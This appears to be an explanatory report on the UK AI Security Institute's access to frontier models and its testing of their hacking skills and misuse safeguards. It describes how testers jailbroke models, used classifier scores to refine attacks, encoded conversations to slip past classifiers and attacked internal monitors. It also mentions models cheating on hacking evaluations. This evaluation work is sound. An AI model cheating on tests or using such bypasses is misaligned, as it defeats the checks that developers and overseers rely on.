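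| Google DeepMind | Testing of its most advanced models by November 2024, and a research agreement from December 2025 | Promised in 2023, but little public detail |
| Microsoft | Joint research on evaluation methods, safeguards and effects on society, from May 2026 | Not mentioned in AISI's announcement |

There is little public information about the AI Security Institute's work with Google DeepMind. In November 2024 AISI named the company among those that had worked with it to test their most advanced models, and a year later the two announced a memorandum of understanding on research. AISI has evidently tested Gemini, since the New York Times profile included it among the models with major safety gaps. But as of late October 2026, no title or summary in AISI's list of posts mentioned a Gemini model, so it is hard to tell how much of that testing took place before release.

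Microsoft looks more like a research partner to AISI than a supplier of unreleased models. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and a study of how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British agreement in similar terms, along with an American one under which the company will develop shared datasets and testing procedures with CAISI.

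### From a model's arrival to the repairs

On the same day in September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the fullest accounts of how the AI Security Institute's access works. The institute confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

Companies give AISI access to their models at different points. Anthropic started with consultations and later gave AISI access at several stages of a model's development. AISI tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the company released those models. OpenAI did not tie AISI's work on biological safeguards to any one launch, and AISI started that work about two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent.

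Neither company's account sets a minimum period of notice, so testers could find a flaw two days before a launch, when the developer may have no time to fix it. Early access also has a drawback, because the model may still change. In November 2025, for instance, AISI published results for a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which may not apply to the version that customers get.

AISI's testers receive more than the chatbot the public will use. Anthropic supplied versions of a model ranging from one with no protections to one with all of them. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to each more heavily protected one. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed, and switched off individual protections so that AISI could attack one part of the system at a time.

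Testers can use the unprotected versions to judge jailbreaks as well as to evaluate capabilities. If an attack gets the protected model to answer a question about a pathogen, they can compare that answer with the unprotected model's to see whether the attacker got real help or only a vague answer.

Both companies also let AISI see how their defences worked. Anthropic gave testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. Ordinary attackers learn only whether the filter stopped them, but a tester who sees the scores can tell whether rewording an attack brings it closer to getting through. OpenAI shared its monitors' chain of thought, the reasoning these models write out before they reach a verdict, which can show why a monitor let something through. Both companies shared their internal rules on forbidden content, and Anthropic included a record of known weaknesses.

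All this help makes AISI's break-in times hard to interpret. The significance of a seven-hour break-in depends on whether the expert could read the classifier's scores. AISI would need to publish what its testers could see along with how long they took.

In return, the developer gets detailed reports of flaws while it can still fix them. After AISI and CAISI found a way to encode harmful conversations so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them, the company redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic kept daily contact with the testers during critical phases, and they also told it where its arguments about risk needed more evidence. A company can also tell its customers that a government has tried to break its safeguards, and OpenAI said that outside analysis builds trust in its products.

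The exchange works best for safeguards, because a company nearly always wants to know about a weakness in its filters. It has less to gain from a public finding that its model cheats or sabotages tasks, and AISI cannot require access for that kind of test.

### What the testers do not see

The companies' own accounts fit the New York Times report that AISI gets no information about training. They list safeguard designs, content rules and monitors' reasoning, but no training data or training methods.

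Not knowing how a model was trained weakens some of AISI's tests more than others. A red team that has obtained instructions for a weapon from a model doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. Training matters more for capability scores, because practice on similar tasks can inflate them, and it matters most for tests of behaviour. If a developer trained a model on scenarios much like AISI's, good behaviour in those scenarios is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and AISI cannot check whether the developer did this.

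AISI also needs information about training if it is to "minimise surprise", the mission ministers gave it. Testing a finished model shows what exists today, but knowing the size of a developer's next training run, or how much of its research AI already does, would give ministers more warning. AISI has had some access beyond finished products. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, work that requires a company to give it access to systems customers never use.

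### Claude Mythos Preview: access that worked

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings on 13 April and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Six days is fast for a government publication. AISI could move that quickly partly because it had already run seven other models through two simulated networks of its own, so it had both the tests and earlier scores for comparison. The six days are also counted from the announcement, which may not be the day AISI got the model.

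Early access usually gives AISI a head start. Once a company releases a model, AISI can use the public version much as any customer can, but not the unprotected versions. A restricted model like Mythos Preview has no public version, so without Anthropic's consent, the British government would have had to rely on what the company or American officials told it.

Other governments were in that position. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, thought the matter serious enough to need every finance minister's attention. AISI's published findings gave these governments an assessment from outside both Anthropic and the United States. Anthropic also benefited, because the findings supported its reason for restricting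 the model.

### Washington takes a hand

In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the effect as essentially a ban on foreign users. Jones reported that the US Department of Commerce worried that people could bypass the models' guardrails. The government later restored access, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) disclosed that AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July.

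The restrictions were a sign of a wider change. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 17 July that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) also noted that the White House called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources disagreed.

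The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework included anything about testers in allied countries.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times first reported this, and Jones and Kelly both said it was the first time the company had left the institute out. The model is for cybersecurity and the life sciences, with looser safeguards than usual, and Anthropic again restricted it to approved users. Kelly added that similar American organisations got access.

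Anthropic explained in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". The company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office avoided the question of Mythos 5.1 and said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and places in its "critical" category for hacking skills. At that point AISI had lost access to Anthropic's newest model but not to OpenAI's, which could have looked like Anthropic's choice.

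On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models.

The account of the request relies on unnamed sources. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, and traced the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment,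 and the White House did not reply.

The request very probably happened, since officials on both sides of the Atlantic gave the same account. Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the company's model. The connection between these two facts and the White House is less certain. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, but the company has not given that as its reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

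The senior official gave two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because whoever has it first can fix or exploit those flaws first. The second was "because they're American companies", which has little to do with security and would apply equally to a harmless model.

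The official also said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

The White House had formally asked only for a delay. AISI can still do its work if US agencies finish a month before a launch, but if they finish on launch day, it loses the period in which its findings could change the product. The request did not stop AISI's work on models it already had. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, AISI published a new evaluation of Astra.

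### The reversal in October

The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph's report. Reuters interpreted the change as a softer American line on international safety work but reported no official reason for it. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

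Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it measures how long the problem was public. AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since its launch on 1 September, a gap of at least 40 days for that model. The request may have predated both reports.

The reversal allowed the companies to share models but did not require them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and the events of 2026 support that conclusion. AISI now gets access only if a company agrees and a foreign government does not block it, and that government can change its mind from one model to the next. A British law requiring access would help if a company refused, but a company facing an American export ban could not obey both governments.

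The episode also showed the limits of the 2024 agreement between the two institutes. Its promise to share access did not prevent the White House from asking for a delay when the models were new and American. The institutes were still cooperating in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model to which neither government controlled access.

### How METR's access compares

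On 15 October, four days after the Telegraph's report, Anthropic announced that it had given METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much deeper access than AISI is known to have had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". Six METR employees got Anthropic equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

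METR had started earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. They were therefore working at Anthropic throughout the weeks when AISI could not get Mythos 5.1.

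Anthropic's stated reason was that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some would help attackers and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see such material and tell the public what they conclude. Dario Amodei's September 2026 pledge went further, promising that embedded evaluators would help assess training processes as well as finished models, whereas AISI does not get compute or training information.

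Anthropic's internal data let METR study questions that no test of a finished model would answer, such as how quickly the company's models were improving. METR estimated about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the company's published claims with a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

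METR has also had unusual access to other companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions chains of thought only for the monitors that AISI was attacking.

In exchange for access, METR accepts that it can publish only part of what it sees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised, but it can remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose this and list, in general terms, the important evidence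 it could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, which they cannot do with AISI's anonymous graphs.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a real check on Anthropic because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The complaint about revocable access applies equally to AISI. AISI is better placed to be independent because it is publicly funded and answers to ministers, although many of its staff also come from the companies.

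AISI would probably struggle to get the same terms even if it asked. Anthropic removed details from METR's report to keep them from competitors, and it might hesitate to let employees of a foreign government see them. The White House objected to British testers using new models before an American review, and it would have more reason to object to their seeing how Anthropic trains those models.

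## Testing how well models can hack

AISI has measured hacking skill since 2023 and has repeatedly needed harder tests as models improved. Its staff began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text, and then to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for multi-step attacks. In 2024 the best models could barely finish a beginner's task, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In November 2026 an OpenAI model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to break into the hardest range AISI had built.

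All the scores below come from capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack and gives it access to the network.

### Single tasks at four levels

A capture-the-flag task isolates one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what software does without seeing its source code. Marking is easy, because the model either produces the hidden text or doesn't. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would usually need to solve them, as its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The table shows how Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model that AISI tested in April 2026, scored at each level. The scores for the three easier levels are approximate and come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended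 enterprise networks end-to-end*.

| Level | Who could usually solve the tasks | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Mythos Preview's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone technical with little security experience | 18 | 2.5 million | about 95% |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 | 2.5 million | about 85% |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | 50 million | about 93% |
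| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 50 million | 73% |

The task counts cover a 70-task subset that AISI keeps for comparisons with older models. The full suite has 96 tasks, so the scores and the counts do not match exactly.

Mythos Preview seems to do better on practitioner tasks than on easier apprentice ones. This is probably because AISI let the model read and write 20 times as much text per attempt at the two harder levels. Scores are not comparable when this cap, called the token limit, differs.

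The most striking change is at the expert level, where no model could complete any task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in almost three-quarters of its attempts. Models can also be very fast. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours. On that single task, the model was roughly 70 times as fast as the estimate for a human.

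### Why one model has two scores

AISI published the 73% score for Mythos Preview on 13 April. Its evaluation of GPT-5.5, published on 30 April, gave Mythos Preview an expert score of 68.6%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists this figure beside 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and describes the tasks as the expert level of an "advanced suite". The article does not explain why the score for Mythos Preview dropped.

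The two figures for Mythos Preview most likely differ because AISI changed the tasks slightly or ran a fresh set of attempts. All four of the later scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105 (72, 75, 55 and 51). Twenty-one tasks with five attempts each would give 105, and AISI used five attempts in April. On that scale, Mythos Preview's 73% would be 77 successes, only five more than its later score. A single task could account for that difference if the model solved it every time in one test and never in the other.

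GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is even smaller, at three more successes in 105 attempts. If the scores on the 21 tasks have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 40 ÷ √21, or about 9 points, so a lead of 2.8 points is well within it. The gap of at least 16 points between these two models and GPT-5.4 is better evidence of a real difference, especially as the models presumably faced the same tasks.

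### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real attacker has to chain dozens of skills together over hours or weeks, and a model can have each skill without being able to combine them this way. AISI therefore had SpecterOps, an American security company, design and build cyber ranges. The company's *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute's thanks for the work.

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It tests persistence and planning as much as technical skill, because a model has to remember what it learned in one part of the network, recognise where that is useful and recover from dead ends.

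The scoring gives credit for partial progress. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so researchers can see how far a failed attempt got. The model works as an agent with a standard set of security tools. When the record of its work grows too long for it to process at once, software condenses the earlier parts.

"Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system of the kind that runs power plants and factories. An attacker has to get through ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers. AISI concluded that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it never reached them.

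Both ranges contain deliberate flaws and start after the attacker has gained access to the network. A success therefore shows that a model can find and follow a route that exists.

### The results of spring 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to solve Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic had also given it to its partners.

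Ten attempts are few, so the true success rates could be quite different from the observed ones. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible true rates. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), then:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

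For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95% interval | Solved Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | No |
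| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 3 of 10 |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so we can't rank the two models from these runs. One model succeeded three times and the other twice, which is as evenly as five successes can be split.

The improvement from 3 to 6 could also be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons, by Fisher's exact test. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real, because the first version had failed there.

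A claim that a model "can" finish the range needs much less evidence, since one genuine success is enough. AISI later found some cheating in all its hacking evaluations, which makes it harder to tell whether a success is genuine.

### How the token budget changes the score

AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the ranges. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 75 million English words. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The rate of 3 out of 10 therefore applies to one model at one token limit, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect a higher rate.

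Token budgets also affect comparisons over time. AISI ran two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million tokens on The Last Ones. They would probably have got further with the full 100 million, although their progress had flattened out early. Several other models had fewer attempts at the larger budget than at the smaller one.

The AI Security Institute has published two studies of how token limits affect hacking tests. In the first, with the security company Irregular, it found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In the second, from July 2026, it found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. The last effect matters most for a government that wants early warning, because a fixed low limit hides part of newer models' progress if they make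 better use of long attempts.

Large token budgets cost little by a government's standards. AISI calculated from list prices that a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview might cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would bring an attempt to around $425. With three successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost about $1,400.

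Testers may have only days before a release, so time can limit them more than money does. AISI has since released optstop, a free tool that runs a test only until the estimate is precise enough.

### How quickly the skill is growing

To measure how fast models are improving, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Researchers test a model on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. AISI's published chart uses 80%.

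In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives both figures and describes the second as an internal estimate.

A time horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold a year (2^(12/8)), while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. Starting from one hour, the time horizon would reach 8 hours after two years on the slower trend and about 34 hours on the faster one. Anyone planning defences two years ahead would prepare for very different attackers depending on which estimate they used, and AISI moved from one to the other in three months.

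Other groups' estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, down from 9.8 months since 2019. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus set the success rate at 50%, a lower standard than AISI's. For software engineering, METR found a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The recent Lyptus and METR rates mean growth of about 4.3-fold and 7.2-fold a year, respectively. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because all three groups tested many of the same models.

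Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both of AISI's trend lines, and AISI said it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. Two models released within weeks of each other are too little evidence to tell.

Both models were also too capable for AISI to measure their time horizons well. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite used for these estimates, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Help Net Security reported. When a model almost never fails, its success rate stays above 80% at every task length in the suite, so researchers have to guess where it would fall to that level. A higher token limit would have made success rates too high for any reliable estimate, so the low limit kept the measurement possible but understated what the models could do.

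These near-perfect scores are consistent with the 73% on expert tasks. Mythos Preview failed about a quarter of the expert tasks even with 20 times the budget, so those tasks must be harder in ways that human completion time does not measure.

### The lag of open-weight models

A developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it matters a lot to defenders when open models reach a given level of skill.

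AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the single tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. From these results AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

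The second model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, shows why AISI uses both kinds of test. On the single tasks it matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when new. AISI could not tell whether models stall on the ranges because one step is too hard or because they lose track during a long task. It also gives the ranges less weight as evidence because it has far fewer of them than single tasks.

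The open models were much cheaper. A full attempt on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the $85 for one attempt with Opus would pay for about 71 with DeepSeek. Many cheap attempts help an attacker if failures are due to chance, but help much less if the model gets stuck in the same place each time. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

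In a joint assessment in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. The model's developer had announced plans to release the weights at the end of that month. Assessing a model before its weights are released gives a government time to warn defenders.

If the lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the match would come between January and April 2027. These dates are only illustrations. AISI warned that its figure cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, and its comparison covered closed models from before those jumps.

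### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview, AISI needed a range that the best models could not finish. In April it had said that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish strong models or track trends. It spent five months working with SpecterOps to design, build and secure a harder range, Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review the security design.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows environments, for general business, administration and research. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control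 of the research environment. The main difference from The Last Ones is that the designers planted no route for the model to find.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The figures in the table come from that post, Zorz, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
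|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for The Last Ones in April. Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

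The success rates here do distinguish the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a Wilson interval of 76% to 100%. AISI counted only the runs that finished for GPT-6 Astra, but one or two extra failures would not change the contrast with Sol. The success rates show no difference between the two Astra models, so the evidence of progress is that time and cost both fell by more than 60%. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on the range, so the results do not show whether other companies had reached the same level.

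The models' methods also surprised the testers. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz notes that AISI had not seen this in any of its earlier ranges. A model that only applies known techniques should fail against systems whose known weaknesses have all been fixed, so this behaviour is a better guide to future attacks than the success rate.

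AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses this label for a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can work without such direction but, for reasons AISI gave, weaker evidence that they can hack well-protected systems.

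The worst problem was a wrongly configured router in the range. It let the models reach protected internal services directly, skipping the intended stage of breaking into the machines on the network's edge. Real networks have mistakes like this too, and the models still had to defeat the defences inside, but the test cannot show that they would have got in from the outside.

AISI had also turned off a group of Windows features that help protect stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. Intruders commonly use stolen login details to move through a network, so turning these features off may have made the task noticeably easier. The simulation's software had last been updated before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

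In other respects the range may have been harder to attack than a typical company. It had no staff to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which help real attackers. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, so a model's success or failure there may not carry over to them.

### The missing defenders

Critics called the restrictions on Mythos Preview overblown, and AISI's spring results gave this view some support. The ranges had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledged these limits and restricted its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", adding that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones.

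Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The Last Ones can't show how much better Mythos is at finding flaws, because the test's designers put them there and a model only has to come across them.

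The Decoder reported other evidence from the spring, which was divided on whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. XBOW, a security company, tested the model with ten experts and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But XBOW judged that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time was often as good or better, and cheaper. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that partners had used Mythos Preview to find many thousands of serious flaws within weeks, though the severity ratings were estimates and Anthropic was describing its own product.

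The case is stronger for the autumn's models. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra against real software, and the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used programs and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* withholds the details while the makers repair the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet check how serious they are. Still, nobody had prepared these targets for the test, so the result addresses Epoch AI's doubt more directly than any range could.

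Zero Energy addresses only half of the objection about defenders. It added defensive software, which the earlier ranges lacked, and the models got past it. But it still had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to attacks in progress, although AISI had said in April that it planned to test against real-time response. This matters because the attacks took a median of 15 hours, which would give an alert team many chances to notice the intruder and disconnect it. A team with nobody on duty at night would have fewer chances, and the fastest run was short enough to finish overnight.

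For many organisations, though, the weakly defended range is the realistic one. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, helped by cheap open models. These conditions are close to those of The Last Ones, and they make the open-weight lag more urgent for most companies than the record on Zero Energy.

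The NCSC nevertheless treated Zero Energy as a turning point. On the day of the results it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that the risk calculation has changed. The range results alone don't fully support that claim, given the router mistake and the missing response team, but Irregular's findings in real software make it reasonable.

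AISI tested what the models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. A person could make a model faster by steering it away from dead ends, and AISI said that human guidance, larger budgets or better supporting software might improve the results.

Ordinary customers also get a more restricted product than the one AISI tested. For GPT-5.5, AISI separately examined the safeguards against its use for hacking. AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent. This was probably the six-hour jailbreak that The New York Times described. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

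## Testing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse

The New York Times profile opens with four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refuses, so they turn to automated attack software, and the chatbot eventually gives them full instructions.

The demonstration shows that the chatbot's safeguards failed against experts with special tools. It doesn't show that the instructions would work or that a novice could follow them. A chatbot's answer can be detailed and confident but wrong, and the reporters did not mention anyone checking this one. The AI Security Institute gives the same warning about its own results, saying that a model's compliance "may not be indicative of risk", because it does not measure whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice.

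Still, according to the AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the answers its testers extract with a successful jailbreak are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The danger of a jailbreak therefore depends mostly on how capable the model is, which AISI tests separately.

### Attack, report, repair, retest

The AI Security Institute says it attacks safeguards to show governments the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. One successful attack can be enough to show the risks, but to help a developer, the testers have to explain how they got in, wait for a repair and attack again.

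OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) shows how the retesting worked for its biological safeguards. The company kept a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found and measured its improved monitoring against them. It also responded to AISI's findings by building special versions of its system that let the testers examine particular parts more closely. AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger over the summer of 2025. OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so the improvement can't all be credited to AISI.

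OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that repeated testing is more useful than a single test before launch. Anthropic added that public reward programmes bring in many varied reports, while a specialist team that knows the system well can find subtler flaws.

AISI would like developers to follow a similar routine themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. A developer should:

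1. state what its safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind;
2. list the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gather evidence that they work, partly from outsiders;
4. plan regular reassessments, since people keep finding new jailbreaks;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

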